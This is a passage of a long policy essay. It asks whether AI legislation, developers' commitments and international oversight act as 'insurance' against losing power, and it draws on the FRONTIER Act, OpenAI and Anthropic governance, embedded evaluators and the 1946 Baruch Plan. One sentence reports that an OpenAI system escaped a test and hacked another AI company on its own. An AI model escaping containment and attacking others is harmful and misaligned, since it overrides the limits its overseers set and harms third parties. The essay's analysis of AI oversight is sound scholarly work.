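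The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no protection against dismissal, and such protection might not survive in court anyway after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The sponsors could at least have required Senate approval, which would have given the opposition some influence whenever it controlled the Senate.

#### Who can stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

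A president who dislikes oversight could choose a secretary who never uses this power. An outside evaluator who finds an imminent danger must refer it within 72 hours, but the bill lets the secretary decide whether to issue an order. A president could also choose a secretary who uses the power too readily against a company the president dislikes. Except for constitutional claims, a court could not review the first order until a final one replaced it, so the company could wait up to 45 days for an ordinary hearing before a judge.

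Republicans who vote for this clause would give the power to an unknown president in 2029, while Democrats who vote for it would first give it to Trump's Commerce Secretary.

#### What would restrain the next president

Unlike Biden's order, the act would remain law until Congress repealed it. Unusually, it would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government tried another route. This would bind a successor, but it mainly protects companies, and a president might get around it by giving a different reason for the restriction.

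Rules under the act would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which would slow a new administration that wanted to rewrite them. The under secretary could by rule raise the thresholds that determine which companies the act covers, but could not lower them. A successor who wanted less oversight could exempt some developers, provided the new threshold still met the act's criteria, while one who wanted more would need Congress to change the law.

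The opposition would have its best means of influence in state attorneys general. Those who opted in would receive reports and could sue companies for violations, so a party that had lost federal power could still enforce the act through the states it governed. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations of the evaluator rules, the state's case would stop until the federal case ended, and it would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a company could perhaps protect it by suing it and settling cheaply.

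The states would lose more than they gained. The act would permanently stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law it was aimed at. The June draft would have preempted more state law, but only for three years. Trahan's office says narrowing the preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected. The safety group ARI still opposed the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

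The July bill does very little to limit the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill would not help a party worried that its successor will use AI to watch opponents or flood voters with propaganda. The June draft included a way to seek redress for unlawful government censorship of AI platforms, which would have restrained presidents of either party. None of the July bill's nine sections covers this, though the sponsors may intend it for a separate bill.

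#### The November proposals

Trahan's revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which should make the regulator harder to neglect than a post that is only named in a definition. It would add the power to order a company to fix a problem before it becomes an emergency. It would also assign evaluators to companies, whereas the July bill lets each company hire its own. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

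The last change is the most useful as insurance, and it came after Democrats had won Congress. The election may have given Trahan more leverage, but the pressure began before it. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding national standards that left states free to go further.

The SAFE AI Act would also leave states that freedom. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy is a Republican in the outgoing majority, and her proposal would protect her side if Democrats took the White House. The Act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but the announcement doesn't specify who would hold that power.

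| | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the regulator? | Commerce Secretary | Probably the president or Commerce Secretary | Announcement doesn't say |
| Who can dismiss the regulator? | Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire | Probably the same | Announcement doesn't say |
| Who chooses a company's evaluator? | The company, from licensed bodies | Evaluators are assigned | Announcement promises an outside check |
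| Can states go further? | Not on three main subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Would it restrain the next president? | Slightly, through procedures and state lawsuits | Somewhat more, because state laws remain | Mainly through the states |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that Congress keeps the July act, but only a 30% chance that a hostile administration would enforce it properly. The protection then has a 27% chance of surviving in practice. With half a term left and the same values as before, Republicans should accept the act as insurance only if their chance of losing the presidency is above about 66%. If state laws could supply the same protection and independently had a 50% chance of lasting, the protection's overall chance of surviving would rise to about 64%, and the threshold would fall to about 37%.

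State laws wouldn't really provide the same protection, since they can't control a president, and keeping them might mean the party has to give up more to get that protection. But the comparison suggests that preemption could turn an attractive deal into poor insurance, even for the party that asks for preemption.

### South Korea in December 2024

South Korea passed a national AI law while its government was collapsing. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

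The law was nearly finished before the crisis, although the dates make it look like a government trying to protect itself before losing power. Members had combined 19 bills into one, and the Assembly's science committee approved it on 26 November, a week before Yoon's declaration. Similar bills had failed in the previous Assembly, which ended in May 2024.

The case also fits the insurance theory poorly because the opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly and had good reason to expect to win the presidency, as it did in June 2025. The theory predicts that Yoon's party would push for strong limits on the next government and that the Democrats would resist them. Instead, both parties supported a law that set few limits on any government.

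The act is quite different from what a losing party that feared surveillance by its successor would have wanted. Much of it promotes the AI industry. It also puts duties on companies, such as telling users when they are dealing with AI and managing the risks of systems used in areas like health care. The science ministry enforces the act, and the president appoints the minister. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

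South Korea's Constitutional Court, which rival factions had created in 1987, could restrain a president, and in April 2025 it unanimously removed Yoon from office. The AI act took effect in January 2026 under his successor, whose government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

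## Would AI developers bind themselves, and is that what they are doing?

AI companies don't face elections, but the people who run them can still lose power. A rival may overtake their company. The government may take it over, or tell it which models to release and to whom. A future legislature may pass much harsher laws than today's. Founders may also lose control of the company they started. A commitment that guards against one of these losses can be useless against the others.

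### What a developer might insure against

A developer that fears a rival needs a law, because its own pledge won't bind anyone else. A pledge may even slow the developer down and make it more likely to be overtaken. Suppose that a developer would lose 10 units, on the scale of the earlier two-term model, by being overtaken, and that a pledge raises the chance of this from 40% to 50%. The pledge then adds an expected loss of 0.9, almost as much as a term's premium, and gives the developer no protection.

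Even a law binds only some of a developer's rivals. With the earlier values, a developer should accept an overseer that is certain to survive if the developer's chance of losing the lead is above about 35%. That threshold rises to about 53% if there is a 40% chance that any company that overtakes the developer will be in a country the overseer can't reach. If that chance is 80%, the developer should refuse, however likely it is to lose the lead.

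A developer may worry more about its own government. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how US officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its programmes, told OpenAI to delay a series of models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for a time. Leicht thinks they did all this with hardly any law to guide them. A developer in this position should want a statute that defines what officials may do, and courts that can review an order quickly. Leicht also favours evaluators outside government, because they weaken the argument that only intelligence agencies have the expertise to judge a model. He admits they wouldn't stop a determined government.

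Fear of harsher laws later is a reason to accept a moderate law now only if the moderate law makes harsher ones less likely, and Congress can always pass another law. The same fear can make companies more cautious about promising anything. After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) warned the law firm's clients to expect more investigations and to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments".

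Founders who fear losing control can try to limit whoever runs the company next, for instance with a board that answers to the company's mission instead of its investors. OpenAI's board was legally independent and had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it couldn't keep him out. It dismissed him in 2023, and he returned within days, after new directors had replaced those who ousted him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

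### OpenAI's founders and the fear of one person in control

OpenAI was founded partly to guard against someone else winning the race to build advanced AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk wrote in February 2016 that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news". In April he said that they had created OpenAI to help keep AI's power "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought and through OpenAI's blog posts.

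Starting a competitor is a way to avoid defeat rather than insure against it. Bylaws that Altman proposed in November 2015 came closer to insurance. They would have required the lab to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. But Altman, Musk and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever would have held three of the five seats, so most of the board would have been the same people who needed its consent.

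By 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

A week later Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that, whatever he intended now, they didn't believe he would give up control as the company approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They objected that the plan would let him "become a dictator" if he wanted to, when other arrangements could rule that out. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and stopped funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

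OpenAI (2024) later summarised Musk's terms as majority ownership and "absolute control", while his email describes control that would shrink. The two versions are compatible, because Sutskever and Brockman worried that nobody could make him reduce his control.

Their letter contains much of the reasoning behind political insurance. Its argument depends only on nobody being able to stop Musk later, whether or not he is a bad person. They also offered to give up their own control and make themselves "easily firable", and they questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. But the limit they insisted on applied to Musk, and refusing power to a partner is much easier than accepting a restraint on power you already have.

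Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, arguing that it had betrayed its purpose as a nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

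### A promise to help the winner

At the end of January 2018, Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same day that OpenAI should be unwilling to risk the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

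This is almost the reverse of political insurance. The promise limits OpenAI only when OpenAI is losing, and it doesn't limit the winner, which gets OpenAI's help and no longer has to compete with it. OpenAI might get some influence over the project it joined, but the winner never agreed to that. OpenAI would also have been the judge of whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. The promise would have worked as insurance if other labs had made it too and had agreed to let a lab that joined them inspect their work.

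The promise was easy for OpenAI to make, because a company that expects to lose gives up little by agreeing to stop once it is losing. By April 2026, Altman could describe OpenAI as "a much larger force in the world" in *Our principles*, which set out five new principles (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) pointed out that the new principles don't mention stepping aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems "before proceeding further", but OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun. He also reserves the right to change the principles and promises to be open about any changes.

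The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) stated in a policy agenda that the five principles guide its work. The company therefore has two published sets of principles, and only the older one, the Charter, includes the promise to stop.

The insurance theory would predict something like this, since a company has more to lose by stopping as its position improves. So would a simpler explanation, that OpenAI became more commercial. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

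### What two attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have objected. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, after OpenAI had accepted about twenty conditions.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company also has to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Under the California Attorney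 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Of the commitments developers have made, this one comes closest to binding oversight as defined earlier, because an outside official can enforce it and OpenAI can't cancel it alone. It still has several weak points. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, notes that the Charter isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The group concludes from this that the promise to stop and assist doesn't legally bind the company, although an attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

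The nonprofit's board is supposed to watch the company, but when the deal closed it had the same members as the company's own board, with one exception. OpenAI had a year to add a second. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the nonprofit has a financial reason to prefer speed, because it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its board can give those up. California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto it. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

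OpenAI's original proposal would have removed the nonprofit's control, which suggests that insurance wasn't the motive, since the company evidently wasn't looking for ways to restrain its future leaders. It accepted limits because two officials could block something it wanted, much as Mexico's president accepted a stronger court in 1994 because he needed the opposition's votes. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants developers bound, because a developer only has to fear being refused something it wants.

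Two parties can together end an agreement that neither can end alone. For years OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026). A future attorney general of California could likewise agree to drop the memorandum.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

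Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, gave an outside group power over their company without an attorney general demanding it. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and the number they choose was to grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

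The trust suits founders who want insurance against losing control. If investors pushed out the present leaders, the new chief executive would face a board that the investors hadn't chosen. This arrangement also limits the founders' own power, because the same board could dismiss them. The trust doesn't protect Anthropic from a rival, though, since the trustees have no say over any other company.

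Shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows. The trust's strength therefore depends on who owns the shares. If the founders and a few big investors can reach the threshold together, the trust restrains each of them only until they agree to change it. Anthropic defended the provision as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental design. That's reasonable, but shareholders could use the same vote to escape the trust's restraints.

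The founders may also have wanted a structure that would attract safety-minded staff and reassure customers. A visible trust does that from its first day, even if the trustees never overrule anyone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, examined developers' unreleased models before any developer gave it a permanent place inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models. In May METR (2026) published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report and a second review of Anthropic's planned changes. It promised a third review if the final text differed significantly.

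In October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving six METR staff roughly the access an employee has (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't block their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their own findings on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to wait before publishing.

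Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But the law puts those examiners there, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR's staff can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but they can't order Anthropic to withdraw it. As earlier sections showed, governments more readily accept watchdogs that inform than regulators that block, and these companies seem to have the same preference.

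An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation may hesitate to publish something that would make it lose its access, even if the developer isn't paying it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes a similar objection to bills under which developers would choose and pay licensed evaluators. He compares these evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable rating.

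Weil would instead require developers to buy ordinary liability insurance, so that the insurer judging a model also pays when it does harm. He accepts that insurers would underprice the worst catastrophes, which no insurer could afford to cover. For those, he suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the damages when any one of them causes a disaster, as the US requires of nuclear operators. Unlike a voluntary pledge, this would give each company a financial reason to want its rivals overseen.

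#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said he considered talking to METR part of his job.

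Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and a company may have good reasons to punish a leak. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and the three wrote that they feared open disagreement on safety had already suffered. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four evaluators about a month later. It may have wanted to repair the damage, or it may already have been negotiating them.

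The rules for evaluators cover what they may see and publish. A right for employees to speak to evaluators without risking their jobs would matter as much, and only a law could stop the company from withdrawing it.

### Who can revoke each commitment

| Commitment | Whom it restrains | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | OpenAI, if it is behind | OpenAI, though the attorneys general might object |
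| OpenAI's agreement with California | Whoever runs OpenAI | OpenAI and the attorney general together |
| Anthropic's trust | Whoever runs Anthropic | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | The company that admits them | Probably that company, once its agreement allows |

None of these commitments restrains a rival that overtakes the company making them. They can insure only against a change of control inside the company, and Anthropic's trust and the agreement with California do this best. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and US rules for medical devices. It describes developers' voluntary commitments as what governs the most capable models in practice, and rates them the weakest design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the table gives little reason to disagree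 with them.

### Insurance or regulatory capture?

Only a law can bind a developer's rivals, so developers' requests to lawmakers are a better test of their motives than their promises. By mid-September 2026, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

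Three competitors who might each lose to the others have a reason to want rules that would restrain whoever wins. They also have a reason to want rules that protect them from newcomers. This would be *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies into a market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer with a different technical approach is about to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own approach.

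A company that wants to capture a regulator and one that wants insurance may therefore start with the same fear of being overtaken. Evidence that a developer feared its rivals doesn't show which it wanted, so we have to look at the rule it asks for. A rule that serves as insurance restrains whoever leads, so that losing is less harmful. Capture instead reduces the company's chance of losing by keeping others from taking the lead.

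If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for an audit, the fee would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The leader could support this rule enthusiastically without fearing the audit. A rule that exempts small developers and gets stricter as models become more capable would fall hardest on the leader, so the leader's support for it would be much better evidence that it wants insurance.

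| Motive | What the developer should ask for | When it should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Limits on whichever company leads, enforced by a regulator it can't control | When it might lose its lead |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Fixed costs, or standards built around its own methods | When newcomers threaten it |
| Escaping strict state laws | A light national law that displaces state laws | When states are about to act |
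| Reputation | Visible commitments that it can revoke | After a scandal or before an investigation |
| Fear of the technology | Strict limits on everyone, including itself | When models become more dangerous, even if its lead is secure |

The reputation explanation fits the embedded evaluators and the new principles best, because these are public and the companies can probably withdraw them. But it can't be the whole explanation, since a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to let six outsiders move freely around its offices and publish what they found. WilmerHale's advice also suggests that promises carry some risk. The firm told companies to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators, presumably because a mismatch could get them into trouble.

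Some of the lobbying is consistent with a wish to escape state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Such relief would be close to the opposite of insurance, because it would remove overseers that a future administration couldn't control. Anthropic fits this explanation less well, because in September 2025 it endorsed California's transparency bill for frontier developers while the state could still have dropped it.

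Developers show less sign of wanting to burden small rivals. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Callander's worry about standards is harder to dismiss, because evaluators who work inside two leading companies may come to see those companies' methods as the correct ones. A newcomer with an unusual model could then fail their tests, even if nobody meant to exclude it.

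Callander also argues that an industry's political power grows while lawmakers wait, so a developer that only wanted friendly rules would do better to delay. Asking for oversight in September is therefore evidence against capture, but only slight evidence, because a company that expected a more hostile Congress after the midterms had a reason to hurry.

Fear of the technology is probably the strongest alternative to insurance as an explanation for why executives want rules. In July an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked another AI company on its own, and the executives called for rules within two months. Leicht considers Anthropic the leading developer, yet its CEO, Amodei, was among them. A leader with a narrow lead might still want insurance, but one frightened of its own models would want the same rules whether or not it expected to lose that lead.

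Altman's principles come closest to an insurance argument. He warns that a few companies could control superintelligence, and he wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to decide the most important questions. A chief executive who expected to run one of those companies would have less reason to give that warning than one who feared being shut out. But OpenAI can rewrite the principles, and the warning would also appeal to anyone who simply dislikes concentrated power.

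Insurance explains Anthropic's trust fairly well, and perhaps part of the executives' appeal for regulation. Outside pressure better explains OpenAI's most binding commitment. The other promises are so easy to withdraw that they don't reveal much. A developer could give stronger evidence by backing a law that lets an independent regulator stop its own next model, without asking for weaker state laws in return. If it still backed that law after pulling well ahead of its rivals, we should suspect it had wanted something other than insurance from the start.

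## Would a state that expects to fall behind accept international AI oversight?

A national law can bind every AI developer in a country but not a rival state, so a government that expects a foreign power to overtake it in AI would need an international overseer that neither state could dismiss alone. How much we can infer from its support for such a body depends on whether it is leading now.

If a leading state accepted oversight, inspectors would immediately see its best models and might delay a system that its army or companies want. By the earlier two-term calculation, an overseer with only a one-in-four chance of restraining a stronger rival is worth these losses only if the leader is almost sure to fall behind.

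A state that never expects to lead has an easier choice. It has no frontier models, so it gives up almost nothing by supporting limits on them, and the limits might restrain a country that could otherwise dominate it. It should want the overseer even if the overseer will probably fail. Its calls for strict limits on frontier AI are therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself. Its reaction to rules on technology it does have, such as face recognition for its police, would be better evidence.

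### The American offer of 1946

The United States offered to put atomic technology under international control while it was the only country with the bomb. In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could keep the country safe from the bigger bombs that would follow.

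In March 1946 a US report, mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. His version kept the authority but added punishments for violators, and he asked for "an international law with teeth in it". In the speech, *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed doing the work in stages, so that success at each stage would build confidence for the next.

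The order of the stages mattered most. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from the Australian foreign minister, set out the terms. Countries would first agree on a system of control, get it working and set punishments. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over what it knew about making them.

Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing a punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block its decisions, so either the Soviet Union or the United States could have broken the rules and then vetoed its own punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this part of the plan unrealistic. Punishing a great power could mean war, whatever the voting rules. The United States also had less use for a veto than the Soviet Union did, because in 1946 it could usually count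 on a majority at the UN.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that the proposal would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing stocks to be destroyed.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Put inspection and control into operation | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
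| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Work out how to control atomic energy |
| Who takes the first big risk | The Soviet Union, by opening its territory | The United States, by disarming |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes |

In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and by 1948 the commission had given up on reaching agreement. According to United Nations records, the Soviet delegation explained the failure by pointing to the commission's original task of preparing both a ban on atomic weapons and a system of control. It argued that this task was part of a wider plan for reducing all armaments.

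The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

### Was the offer insurance?

Bush and Conant's reasoning resembles the insurance theory. They expected their country to lose its monopoly soon, thought the consequences would be severe, and wanted a limit that would still apply afterwards. The final stage would also have bound the United States as tightly as any other country.

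But not everyone in Washington expected the monopoly to end so quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. The United States could also expect to have more bombs than the Soviet Union for years after the first Soviet test, so losing the monopoly would not immediately mean losing the lead. An official who expected both a long monopoly and a continued lead after it would have seen little need for insurance.

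The order of the stages fits more than one motive. Baruch said that a country needed a "guarantee of safety" before it gave up winning weapons (reproduced by the American Institute in Taiwan). A country seeking insurance would want that guarantee first, but so would a country trying to keep its advantage as long as possible.

If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and the knowledge of how to build more. It would also have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and laboratories. The Soviet Union would have had no bombs and fewer secrets. An American government that cared only about insurance might have reduced this imbalance, such as by pausing production during the talks. The United States instead kept making bombs, and in July 1946 it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

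The United States probably made its offer because it feared losing its nuclear monopoly, and its wish to keep that advantage for as long as possible helps explain the terms. The Soviet Union might have refused better terms too, since a state that expects to have the bomb in a few years has good reason to refuse a treaty that would stop it from building one. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

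### Why a rising state's promise isn't enough

The leader and the rising state may fail to make a deal even if both want one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that two states can fight even when each knows how strong the other is and a peaceful bargain would benefit both. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

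In an invented example, a leader and a rising rival have to divide something worth 100 now and another 100 in ten years. If they confront each other now, the winner takes both. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and each side loses 10 from the confrontation itself, so the leader can expect 150 and the rival 30. If they instead agreed to split both amounts 80–20, they would get 160 and 40, which is better for both.

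In ten years, however, the leader's chance of winning will have fallen to 30%. The rival could then expect 60 from a confrontation over the second 100, so it won't settle for 20. It only has to offer the leader 20, the most the leader could expect from fighting. Even if the rival let the leader keep all of the first 100, the leader would end up with 120, less than it could expect from acting early. Both sides would still prefer the deal that the rival can't credibly promise.

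A slower decline would make a bargain possible. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 70%, it could count on 60 in ten years, and the rival could offer enough now to make waiting worthwhile. In Powell's account, large and rapid shifts in power prevent agreement.

An outside body that held the rival to the 80–20 split would solve the problem. If the leader kept all of the first 100, it should accept the deal as long as the body had at least a 50% chance of enforcing the second split. But an international body gets most of its strength from its members, and by the time the leader needed protection, the rival would be the strongest member.

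In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could make a promise the other would believe. The Soviet Union might build a bomb in secret, and the United States might refuse to give up its bombs at the last stage, when it would already have everything it wanted from the deal.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly, although a few Americans argued for it. The theory can explain this if war would have caused large enough losses. In the example, if a confrontation causes each side losses of more than 60, the leader should wait even if it expects to get nothing later.

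With AI, a state could act early by much easier means than war. It could sabotage a rival's data centres, cut off the rival's chip supply, or skip safety tests to increase its own lead. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. We would expect this from a leader worried about a rising rival, though the United States also has a simpler reason, which is to keep the chips away from China's military.

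Fearon also considered bargains over things that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic territory. A state that gives up a hill may later be unable to defend the valley. AI oversight could have this problem if inspectors learned how the leading models worked and took that knowledge home. By accepting oversight, the leading state would then speed up its own decline. An overseer could reduce this risk by counting chips and measuring electricity use, which reveals less about how a model works. However, this would also make it harder to tell whether the model is dangerous.

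### Insurance against a successor at home

States have accepted international courts when they were afraid of what their own future governments might do. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) studied the 1949–50 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments had to decide whether the convention's court would have authority over every member, and whether individuals could bring complaints against their own state. He counted a government as supporting binding enforcement only if it wanted both to be mandatory.

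| Type of government in 1950 | Supported binding enforcement | Did not support it |
|---|---|---|
| New democracies | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established democracies | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Not yet stable democracies | None | Greece, Turkey |

The voting pattern is striking even though West Germany took part in the talks without a vote, Luxembourg sometimes abstained, and Belgium changed sides late in the negotiations. Great powers do not appear to have imposed the convention, since the United States was absent and Britain was opposed. Nor do old democracies seem to have spread their ideals by persuasion, since they did not lead the supporters. Moravcsik also finds that neither owning colonies nor having suffered a German invasion explains the votes.

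In his explanation, governments weighed the loss of freedom to govern against protection from a relapse into dictatorship. Britain had little fear of dictatorship and no tradition of judges overruling parliament, so it stood to lose more than it gained. In France, the Communist Party was winning more votes than any other, and memories of the wartime Vichy regime were fresh. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist politician whom Fascists killed in 1924.

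The reluctant governments still got much of what they wanted. The final convention let each member state choose whether to accept the court's authority and individual complaints, and it took decades for every member to accept both.

This is the same motive as in the domestic cases, but a successor can't pack the court because other countries choose most of its judges. A successor can still leave the convention, as Greece's military rulers did in 1969. Greece rejoined only after they fell.

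Scholars disagree about how far the finding extends. Simmons, in *Why Commit*, considers Moravcsik's account of postwar Europe persuasive, but across more countries, years and treaties she finds better evidence that governments commit because they absorb the standards of the states around them. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse are closer to Moravcsik, since they expect old democracies and dictatorships to have little reason to join human rights bodies that demand a lot of their members. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* argues that earlier tests, including Moravcsik's, are inconclusive because the decisions they examine don't always give an institution real authority to monitor governments.

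The European case suggests a way around the commitment problem for AI. France could benefit from the court whether or not Britain accepted it, since the court would restrain a future French government. A country that fears its next government will use AI to watch the opposition could likewise accept binding oversight without waiting for the United States or China to do so. This wouldn't protect it from a foreign rival, and it would work best for a country that is democratic now but unsure of staying so.

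### What the United States, China and other states support

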